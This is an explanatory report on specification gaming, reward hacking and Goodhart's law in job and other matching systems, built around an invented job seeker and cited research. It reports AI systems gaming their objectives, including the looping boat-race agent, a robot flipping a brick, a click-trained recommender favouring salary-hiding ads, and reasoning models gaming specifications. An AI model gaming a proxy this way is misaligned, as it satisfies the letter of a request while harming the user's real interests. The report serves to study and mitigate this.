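# Specification gaming in matching systems that take users' stated criteria literally

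## What it means for a matching system to follow criteria literally

A matching system is software that selects, ranks or assigns options for a person, such as jobs, partners, courses, homes or goods. Most first ask the user what to look for. Her answers are her stated criteria, whether she gives them as form entries, filters, a ranked list or a plain request. The system then searches for the options that fit them best. Sometimes an option fits every criterion and is still wrong for her, because she left something out, misjudged what she wanted or had no way to express it.

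Matching systems differ in what they match and how. A job board ranks vacancies against the occupation, pay and place that a job seeker has entered. A dating site does the same with other members' age, location and habits. Matches in both hiring and dating are two-sided, meaning that both parties must accept them. A course-allocation scheme takes all students' ranked lists and assigns the limited seats at once. A shopping agent, the newest of these systems, starts from an ordinary sentence. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, gives the example of a buyer who wants a work laptop for up to 35,000 hryvnias, with good battery life and a weight of up to 1.5 kilograms. The agent turns the request into concrete criteria, discards the models that fail and compares the rest. It has to convert "good battery life" into a number, which the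 buyer may never see. Some agents can now also pay, through a digital wallet that OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). For now, the user reviews the items and the total and approves each purchase, though the aim is to give agents more control eventually, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) explain that job recommenders commonly score each pairing of a job seeker with a vacancy, sort the vacancies by score and show the top few. They worked with the French public employment service, where job seekers declare criteria including a desired occupation, the lowest wage they would accept and a maximum commuting time. The service's matching algorithm turns these criteria into the score it optimises by grading each vacancy between zero and one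 on each characteristic and combining the grades, mostly by a weighted average. This is a weighted score, which multiplies how well an option meets each criterion by that criterion's fixed importance and adds the results. Other systems, or the same ones at an earlier stage, apply hard filters, which remove every option that fails a criterion, whatever the option's other merits.

With either method, the software treats the job seeker's criteria as a test to pass or a quantity to maximise, though she offered them as a description of what she wanted. Any procedure that searches for the option with the highest score is an optimiser, whether it is a one-line sort or a large trained model.

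### An invented job seeker

Odile, an invented example, is a payroll clerk looking for work. She fills in a form on a job site, asking for a payroll clerk post that pays at least €2,200 a month and has a commute of no more than 40 minutes. The top result meets all three criteria: it is a payroll clerk post that pays €2,300 a month and is 35 minutes away. But the employer announces shifts only a day ahead, including evening shifts, and Odile collects her son from school at half past four. She would leave within weeks, if she took the post at all. The form had no field for how an employer sets its hours, and she might have left one blank anyway, because every office she had worked in closed at four.

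Odile's intended goal, the outcome she meant the criteria to bring about, was a job worth keeping. The site cannot measure that on the day she registers, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that the optimiser targets in place of the goal. Here the proxy is the fit between a vacancy and three fields. The difference between the objective given to the optimiser and the intended goal is a misspecification. The software has not malfunctioned, and an engineer who checked the offer against the request would find it correct.

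CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as telling a machine-learning system precisely what its designers want from it. In a matching system, the designers share that task with the user. They decide which questions to ask and how much each answer counts, and the user supplies the answers. Either can therefore introduce a misspecification. In Odile's case both did, because the designers left out a field and she left out a need that she had never had to state.

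### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The terms for such failures come from research on artificial agents, where the objective is usually a formula and nobody can appeal to common sense to fill its gaps. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its first examples are King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and finds that his food does too, and a student who gets marks for correct homework, copies the answers and learns nothing.

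The best-known case from software is a boat race. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed it would track progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

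Krakovna and her co-authors blame the description of the task. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and if the purpose was only to test it, a clever loophole is even a good sign. Their example of a robot arm stacking toy bricks comes closest to a form with missing fields, like Odile's, which listed three conditions when she needed at least four. The designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red brick over. A fuller description would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the brick to line up with the blue one, and they note that such a condition is easy to miss.

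They add that a strong optimiser may find a loophole in a slightly wrong objective that a weak one might never come across, so careful specification matters more as the search improves. This applies even to a job board that only sorts, because sorting every vacancy on file is an exhaustive search. The data that Bied and colleagues used to train their algorithms contained 516,776 distinct vacancies. A person reading that many advertisements one by one would settle on a tolerable job long before reaching the highest-scoring one.

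How much harm a misspecification does also depends on the options available to the system. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that the boat-race agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment. The same goes for Odile's three criteria. In a town where every payroll office kept office hours, they would have served her well, and nobody would have noticed that anything was missing.

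Reward hacking, in the sense used here, is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal, which it raises in ways that nobody intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in 2022. Call a complete way of behaving a policy, and write J(π) for the reward that policy π can expect to collect. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

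J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

In words, somewhere among the available policies there is a change that improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean and cares about all of them equally, but asks only for the attic. By the request, cleaning the attic (worth 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (worth 0); by the owner's real wishes it loses, 1 to 2. The proxy is hackable. Had the owner asked for the attic and the bedroom and forgotten only the kitchen, no such reversal could occur. So an incomplete request is not always a dangerous one, and what matters is how much the omitted items weigh against the stated ones. (The mathematics of omission has a literature of its own.)

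The same test applies to Odile's case, with vacancies in place of policies. Suppose a second payroll post pays the same, keeps office hours and is 45 minutes away. The site's score puts the shift-work post first, but Odile would put it last. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if an agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. A matching system chooses from a finite list of options, so the general impossibility result does not settle its case, but there is no guarantee that the few fields on a form make up an unhackable proxy.

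Economists had met the general pattern long before. Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and seen their relationship with inflation break down; the popular wording dates from 1997. Researchers are still working out when the adage holds. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, the simplest of which can occur without anyone exploiting a loophole or acting in bad faith. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, picking the highest measured values selects for high error as well as high merit, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks. They consider this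 effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that its size depends largely on whether very large gaps between measure and goal are extremely rare or just uncommon.

### Three failures that share a name

The literature uses "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" inconsistently. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, at any stage. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then, a few lines later, lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. This loose usage causes some confusion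 about matching systems because it groups together three failures with different causes.

Odile's bad offer is a case of *literal compliance*, in which a fixed procedure carries out an incomplete or mistaken request. The procedure does not learn, and anyone who knew the weights and the vacancies could have predicted its answer. The offer was bad only because what she asked for differed from what she needed, so the obvious places to look for a fix are the form, the weights and the conversation with the user.

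*Reward hacking* requires a system that learns. Suppose the job site replaces its fixed weights with a model trained to increase clicks. It now relies on behavioural preferences, which a system infers from what users do (clicks, messages, applications) rather than from what they say. The model may come to favour advertisements that hide the salary, because people have to open them to find out what the job pays. No designer chose that, and Odile did not ask for it. Krakovna and her co-authors raise a subtler worry about a hypothetical system for directing traffic, which could earn its reward by giving useful directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. A job site trained to improve the fit between offers and criteria could likewise raise its score by finding better vacancies or by learning to prompt Odile until she lengthens her maximum commute.

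In *strategic adaptation*, people outside the system change what they do or say in order to score well. An employer who knows that the site filters on pay can advertise a figure that includes a bonus few employees ever receive, and Odile's €2,200 minimum no longer protects her. Manheim and Garrabrant class this behaviour as adversarial because an agent with its own goals exploits a measure someone else chose. They connect it with Campbell's law, which says that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Skalse and his co-authors cite a real case in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. This can happen even when the procedure is simple and the user's criteria are sound, because outsiders respond to the measure once it is in use. A repair that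 ignores how they will respond may not last.

This report counts all three failures as specification gaming, though some researchers would use the term only for reward hacking. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an agent exploiting a literal reward, typically through a shortcut that people discover only after training or deployment, and distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. By that standard, a sorted list of vacancies is not an example of gaming. The narrower usage has some merit, because saying that a weighted average "exploited" Odile's request suggests that it searched for loopholes when it only did arithmetic, and draws attention away from whoever designed the form. But the DeepMind definition does not mention learning, and the result for Odile is the same whether a formula or a trained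 model produced it. Each case below is named after the failure it shows.

One offer can involve more than one of these mechanisms. A model trained on clicks learns from advertisements that employers have already written to attract clicks, which combines reward hacking with strategic adaptation. Agents built on language models are even harder to classify because they carry out a literal request but also show behaviors learned in training. Every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its specification at least some of the time.

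## How stated criteria become filters and weights

To compare what Odile wants with what employers offer, a conventional job site has to turn both into entries that software can check. It does so in several steps, each of which rests on an assumption about her. The site follows the same steps when the user is an employer, whose stated criteria are the requirements in a job description and whose options are the applicants.

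### From a form to a shortlist

Odile first picks "payroll clerk" from the site's fixed menu of labels. This works reliably only if the menu contains what she means and employers use the same label for the same work. If an employer has labelled its post "wages administrator", she may never see it. Free text does not solve this if the software looks for exact words. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*, Fofanah (2026) simulated 1,000 pairings of a résumé with a job description, varying the wording of the résumés but not the qualifications they described. A screen that counted shared keywords rejected 55 percent of the qualified candidates, while a screen that compared meanings rejected 8 percent. In a typical mismatch, one text said "statistical analysis" and the other said "data modeling".

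The gap is an illustration, not an estimate for real employers. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), a companion paper, concedes that the direction of such a result is expected, because the data were built to contain varied wording. Fofanah also meant the two screens to accept similar numbers of people, but the published error rates imply that the meaning-based screen accepted about 40 percent more, which would explain part of its advantage.

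Next, the site codes each answer as a number, a category or a yes/no value, assuming that whatever the code leaves out does not matter. Hiring software often reduces a work history to whether it contains a gap of more than six months. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman et al., 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, points out that such a code cannot show what caused the gap. The software treats a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness and a military family's relocation alike.

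The system then applies hard filters, which reject any option that misses a criterion, however narrowly. If the limit is 40 minutes, a filter rejects a 41-minute commute just as it rejects a four-hour one, and no salary can make up for it. Some criteria should work this way, such as a hospital's requirement that surgeons hold a medical licence. But Odile meant 40 minutes only as a round number, and the filter removes the payroll post 45 minutes away that would have suited her better.

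The options that remain get a weighted score, the method that the French employment service mostly uses. If each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and the option earns a grade gᵢ between 0 and 1 on it, the score is

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

Suppose the site gives occupation a weight of 0.5, pay 0.3 and commute 0.2. A drop of 0.2 in the pay grade then always lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.3 in the commute grade, whether the job pays well or barely covers the rent. The formula also leaves out interactions between criteria. A long commute matters less in a job with two office days a week, but the formula deducts the same amount for it regardless of the number of office days.

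Blank fields need a rule too, and the user rarely sees it. Suppose a vacancy earns full grades for occupation and commute but does not state its pay. If the site counts the blank as a failure, the vacancy scores 0.7. If the site assigns a grade of 0.5 for pay, the score is 0.85, and if it ignores pay and rescales the other weights, the score is 1. A rival vacancy that matches on occupation and commute but states pay slightly below what the user asked for, earning a pay grade of 0.8, scores 0.94. The vacancy with no stated pay therefore ranks second under the first two rules and first under the third.

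Last, the site sorts the options and cuts the list, which assumes that the options just above and below the cut-off really differ. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, explains in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer may reject an application below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it. Even without a threshold, people miss the options ranked below the point where they stop reading.

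### What ten filters do together

Filters that each wrongly reject a few suitable people can together reject many. Suppose an employer applies ten filters, each of which passes 70 percent of applicants, and that passing one has no bearing on passing another. About 28 in 1,000 applicants (0.7¹⁰) would pass all ten. If each filter wrongly rejects 5 percent of the suitable applicants, only about 60 percent of them (0.95¹⁰) would pass all ten, and the employer would lose the other 40 percent.

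If ten filters each wrongly reject 5 percent of suitable candidates, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 40 percent. Real criteria are seldom independent. The loss can range from 5 percent, if all ten filters wrongly reject the same people, to 50 percent, if each rejects different people. Requirements such as years of experience and seniority of the last post tend to go together, which would put the loss somewhat below 40 percent.

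Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are suitable. Each filter independently passes 95 percent of the suitable applicants and 70 percent of the others.

| Applicants | Pass all ten filters | Fail exactly one | Fail two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 suitable | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 980 others | 28 | 119 | 833 |

Of the 40 people on the shortlist, 12 (30 percent) are suitable, compared with 2 percent of the original pool. An employer who looks only at the shortlist has good reason to be pleased, but it leaves out eight suitable people. *The Algorithmic Barrier* notes that rejected candidates get no feedback and the errors go unrecorded, so nothing shows the employer that these eight were missed.

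Long lists of filters usually build up as employers add new requirements to old job postings. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 72 percent of employers said they reuse the existing posting or change it slightly for middle-skill jobs (roughly, those that need training but not a university degree). Their hiring suggests that many of the requirements are dispensable, since 47 percent said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires had met all of them.

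### How much hiring software rejects by itself

*Hidden Workers* is the usual source for the claim that software turns away good applicants. It surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, before the pandemic and before language models came into general use. Among those whose organisations used recruitment software to manage candidates, 88 percent said it filtered out highly skilled candidates who could do the job but did not fit the exact criteria, and 94 percent said the same of middle-skill candidates.

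These figures reflect executives' opinions about whether this happened, not measured rejection rates. The percentages combine the answers "sometimes", "often" and "always", so an executive who suspected an occasional mistake counts the same as one who thought the system failed every day. The trade publication HR Dive reported that employers said qualified candidates were "rejected outright", which is stronger than the wording of the question. The study's other widely quoted figure, that over 90 percent of employers used such software to "filter or rank" candidates, combines removing candidates with ranking them.

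Many recruiters dispute the claim that applicant tracking systems (ATS), the software that collects and organises job applications, automatically reject résumés. Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* reports interviews with 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025. Twenty-three said their systems do not automatically reject anyone for the content or format of a résumé. The other two used systems that reject people below a set level of match or experience. Enhancv sells a résumé builder, and 25 interviews are too few to give a national rate.

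The recruiters' denial is also narrower than it seems. Eighty-four percent of them rely on knockout questions, which ask for a yes or no about matters such as work permits, licences and location. These questions are hard filters, and an employer can set them to reject applicants immediately. One recruiter described a system that automatically removes anyone without a bachelor's degree when the post requires one. Another estimated that a question about residence and visa sponsorship eliminates about 30 percent of applicants for technical roles. Several said that people go unseen because of the large number of applicants, not because of software. One recruiter might start interviewing after the first 300 résumés if they include strong candidates, which makes the date of application an unstated criterion.

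Larger surveys also find that employers use screening software in different ways. Resume Genius, another résumé-builder company, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers for its *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026). Forty-nine percent said they still review résumés personally and use the software to flag, rank or organise them, while 37 percent let it screen out applications on criteria they have set. Only 6 percent said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Use of AI for screening may be growing fast. The company's *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) puts it at 58 percent of hiring managers, up from 35 percent in 2025. But the *Insights* survey, also from 2026, found 35 percent using AI to screen or rank applications, so differences between the surveys may explain some of the rise.

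Employers may also misjudge how much their software decides. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many were likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that most employers regard their tools as decision support, often because a recruiter reviews the shortlist at some point. But that recruiter may never see the applicants the software has already removed.

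A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, has not settled the matter either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued in November 2026 that each employer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also said that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments and is due to hold a hearing on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the outcomes, applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether software scored them. The filings give no count of applicants the software rejected, so the size of the problem is unknown.

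### When a language model reads the résumé

A language model does not need matching keywords, which should reduce the vocabulary problem, but it can still misjudge whether an applicant meets a criterion. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and one to three more. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or declare a tie. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83 to 90 percent of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in half or fewer. When they differed by three, GPT-5 was correct in 98 or 99 percent. For most models, the great majority of errors came from failing to choose rather than choosing the weaker candidate. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but they did worst on small differences, which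 the researchers suspect are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

Newer models have trouble detecting missing qualifications. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models with publicly available weights on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. After removing three required qualifications from a résumé, they asked each model to check for them one by one. Detection ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These models sometimes credit people with skills that their résumés do not mention, which is the opposite of a keyword filter's error of rejecting people who describe a skill in other words.

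Scores from 0 to 100 reflected missing qualifications better than a choice between shortlisting and rejecting. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the three qualifications were removed, yet it still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. But the same score means different things from different models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a cut-off of 60 would be stricter than MiniMax-M3's recommendations and more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

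Roy and colleagues also found that required qualifications affected the score by different amounts in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. The models were in effect applying weights that no employer had set. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.

### Repairs

The simplest repair is to soften the limits. A site could give full marks for a commute of up to 40 minutes and reduce the score steadily to zero at 60. The payroll post 45 minutes away would then score 0.75 for its commute and, with full marks for occupation and pay, 0.95 overall. Odile would see it just below the shift-work post, which has a perfect score. The site would still need information about her hours to rank the payroll post first.

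Employers can also use fewer filters. Fuller and colleagues recommend a short list of must-have skills and experience associated with good job performance. In the example of 1,000 applicants, going from ten filters to four would cut the loss of suitable people from 40 percent to about 19 percent. It would also lengthen the list from 40 names to about 250, so the employer would need a good way to rank them.

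Another option is to keep the filters and show the near misses separately. Of the eight suitable people the ten filters excluded, six had failed only one filter. The employer would have to find those six among 125 near misses, which may be worth the effort for a hard-to-fill post but not for one that draws 1,000 applicants every month. Glancing at a few near-miss vacancies takes a job seeker much less effort.

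A system can also show users how many candidates they would gain by dropping each filter. In the same example, nearly 300 applicants fail any given filter, but almost all of them also fail another, so dropping that filter would add only about a dozen names to the shortlist. The system should report this smaller number to the employer, not the total who fail the filter.

The last repair, proposed by Fuller and colleagues, replaces "negative" filters, which exclude people for lacking a degree or having a gap in their employment, with "affirmative" ones that look for the skills the job requires. A military veteran who has the skills but not the civilian certificate would then remain under consideration. Many managers seem open to this. In Resume Genius's *Insights* report, 79 percent of the managers surveyed agreed that self-taught skills or a strong portfolio are as valuable as formal education,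 although 72 percent said that the level of a degree still matters. *Hidden Workers* recommends the change but does not test it. If an employer uses a skill as a hard filter, the software still removes anyone who describes that skill in words it does not recognise. Skills are also easier to claim than degrees, which helps applicants who write their résumés to suit the filter.

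## What happens to the things the user did not mention

Odile's form had no field for working hours, so a post with regular hours scores no higher than an otherwise identical one with evening shifts. If the system only picks from existing vacancies, her hours are left largely to chance. But a system that can change the vacancies can raise a post's score by making its hours worse, because an employer that stops paying for regular shifts can put the money into salary.

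### When the system can change the options

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can act on the world only through a machine. The person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person names only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase a proxy based on those.

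Their first theorem shows that when the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would improve the proxy, so the state would not be final. This holds however much the person cares about the unmentioned attribute, because the proxy does not include it.

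The lowest value may still be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions that together make it intolerable. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, leads to something either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person below any given level of utility, however low. This is true for any choice of named attributes and any method of optimisation that continues until the proxy reaches its limit. The first condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less to the person or requires giving up more of the others.

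In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls, whichever two they optimise.

The same arithmetic applies to Odile if an agency's software can negotiate the terms of a job. Suppose she cares equally about pay, a short commute, predictable hours and a manageable workload, and she grades each from zero upwards and adds up the grades. The employer can offer any combination whose squared grades sum to at most 100, so each extra point on one attribute uses up more of that 100 than the last. Odile mentions only pay and commute, and the software raises both together.

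| Stage | Pay | Commute | Hours | Workload | Score (pay + commute) | Odile's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but Odile gains four points and then loses nearly six. Anyone who tested the software only to the midpoint would conclude that pay and commute were good criteria. Her loss stops at 14.1 because no grade can go below zero. If her workload could get bad enough to ruin her health, and the employer kept saving money by making it worse, she could lose far more.

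Economists know a version of this problem from employment contracts. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on their result and argues that the problem grows as an AI agent gains tools, because the number of things it can affect multiplies while designers add checks at most in proportion to the tools. The paper assumes these growth rates rather than measuring them. The assumption is plausible for an agent that can negotiate terms, rewrite applications and book interviews, but much less so for a job board that only sorts.

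### Two remedies and their combination

One remedy is to limit the machine's impact by forbidding it to change any unmentioned attribute. Every gain in a suitably built proxy is then a real gain. But this may leave little room for improvement. At the start of Odile's example, hours and workload take up 98 of the employer's 100 units. With both held at 7, pay and commute cannot rise, and she stays at 16. The rule is also hard to apply, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because someone has to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

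The other remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. At regular intervals, the person looks at the current state and either names the attributes that would now bring her the most value for the resources they use or switches the machine off. At the start, a small amount of the employer's resources brings Odile seven times as much value when spent on pay as when spent on predictable hours, so she names pay and commute. She switches the machine off when all four grades reach 5, for a total of 20 points, the most the employer can offer.

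The guarantee of improvement holds only if the machine makes changes slowly relative to how often the user checks. It also assumes the machine lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a named one. If it might waste resources instead, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The user must also be able to see what has changed. Odile can object to evening shifts if the draft contract lists them, but not if she discovers them in her second week.

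Combining the remedies does better in theory. At each step the person names two attributes, the one that would add the most value per unit of resources and the one that would add the least, and the machine holds everything else fixed. Odile could first have the software trade workload for pay, which moves both to 5 and brings her total to 18. Trading hours for commute then brings it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best possible outcome if the assumptions of both remedies hold.

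On an ordinary job site, updating the proxy means showing Odile real vacancies, letting her change her criteria and searching again. This is easier if the site keeps its predictions about vacancies separate from her preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) studies predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a worker will stay for a year. Under certain conditions, training a model without anyone's preferences and applying those preferences afterwards is at least as good for every later decision as building them into the training. Building them in can be better when people find it too much work to apply their preferences to detailed predictions, which may well be true of someone looking for work in the evenings.

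Designers could also limit the optimiser's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If its capabilities are constrained enough, such an agent can improve on the present situation. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". In Odile's table, this means stopping near the midpoint, which is easy to find only because the table lists her total.

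### Choosing the best of what exists

Most matching systems cannot negotiate and only choose. Suppose every vacancy has a score and a true value, meaning how well it would serve Odile. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal, with correlation r. A vacancy with score s then has an expected true value of r × s. If mₙ is the highest score to expect among n vacancies,

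expected true value of the top-scoring vacancy = r × mₙ.

There is no simple exact formula for mₙ, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) shows that (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ is very close. The table uses this formula and a correlation of 0.3, to represent a form that captures a modest part of what Odile cares about. The last row has as many vacancies as the French data set that Bied and colleagues used.

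| Vacancies searched | Expected top score | Expected true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| 516,776 | 4.74 | 1.42 | 3.3 |

Searching more vacancies helps in this case, but the returns diminish quickly. A vacancy picked at random has an expected value of 0, and every row in the table is higher. The chance that the top result is worse than an average vacancy falls from about 32 percent with ten vacancies to about 16 percent with 1,000. If better questions raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, the top result from ten vacancies would have an expected value of 0.92, almost as high as the expected value with the original form and 1,000 vacancies.

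A wider search also turns up larger lucky errors, so the top result falls further short of how good it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable effect regressional Goodhart, the first of their four varieties of Goodhart's law. It makes Odile's results disappointing, but no worse than those a smaller search would have found.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variety as apparently the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount each score according to its reliability. The discount changes the ranking only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a detailed advertisement scores 1.5 and a vague one scores 2, but the correlation between score and true value is 0.6 for detailed advertisements and 0.3 for vague ones. Their expected values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the detailed advertisement should come first.

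Even when selection works, the top result is seldom the best vacancy. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with a correlation of 0.25 between two measures, the option ranked first on one was also first on the other 17.9 percent of the time among ten options and 11.1 percent among twenty, compared with 10 and 5 percent by chance. A 50 percent chance of a match requires a correlation of about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with a hundred. The top-scoring option is still well above average, so the score has some use.

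The order of the results near the top is even less informative. With an overall correlation of 0.3, the correlation within the top 1 percent of scores is only about 0.1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign because the true value of the best-scoring options keeps rising as the cut-off gets stricter, even though the score stops distinguishing among them. Odile would therefore lose little by looking through several dozen high-scoring posts instead of taking the first, and she might notice the shift patterns.

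### When searching harder does harm

The calculation above assumes that a higher score is always a good sign. This assumption can fail at the top of the range, where a criterion may trade off against something the user left out. Among ordinary payroll posts, better pay may go with a better employer, but the highest-paid posts may pay more because they involve evening shifts.

Suppose a vacancy with score s has a true value of s − s²/4, which rises until s reaches 2 and then falls. The correlation between score and value across all vacancies is now 0.94, far higher than before. But the expected value of the top-scoring vacancy is 0.86 with ten vacancies, 0.58 with 1,000 and −0.89 with 516,776, while a random pick averages −0.25. In the largest file, picking the top-scoring vacancy is therefore worse than picking at random. The score would still look excellent in a study of typical vacancies,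 because only about 2 percent of them score above 2.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. They say it can happen because designers fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

Harm can also come from rare, very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how raising the cut-off for accepting options affects their expected true value when the score equals true value plus an independent error. If the error has light tails, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, the expected value of the accepted options keeps growing, assuming there is no upper limit to how good an option can be. If the error has much heavier tails than true value does, a very high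 score is usually the result of a huge error, and the expected value falls back to that of a random pick.

A typing mistake can make the top result worse as the number of vacancies grows. Suppose a site sorts vacancies by advertised pay, and one advertisement in 500 gives the annual salary in the monthly field, with good and bad jobs equally likely to have the error. Any such advertisement goes to the top. The chance that the list contains at least one is 2 percent with ten vacancies and 86 percent with 1,000. If the correlation between pay and true value is otherwise 0.3, the expected value of the top result falls from 0.45 with ten vacancies to 0.13 with 1,000.

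Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward avoids the problem. The French employment service's grades are bounded between zero and one. A post with a salary mistyped too high would get full marks for pay, but so would every other post that meets the job seeker's minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how high a correlation strict selection requires when the errors have heavy tails. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A site that shows ten vacancies out of 516,776 is selecting the top 0.002 percent. These limits do not apply to normally distributed errors, for which they find only a very weak effect, so an operator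 needs to know which kind of errors its scores have. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score the output of language models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A job site could run similar tests on its own scores.

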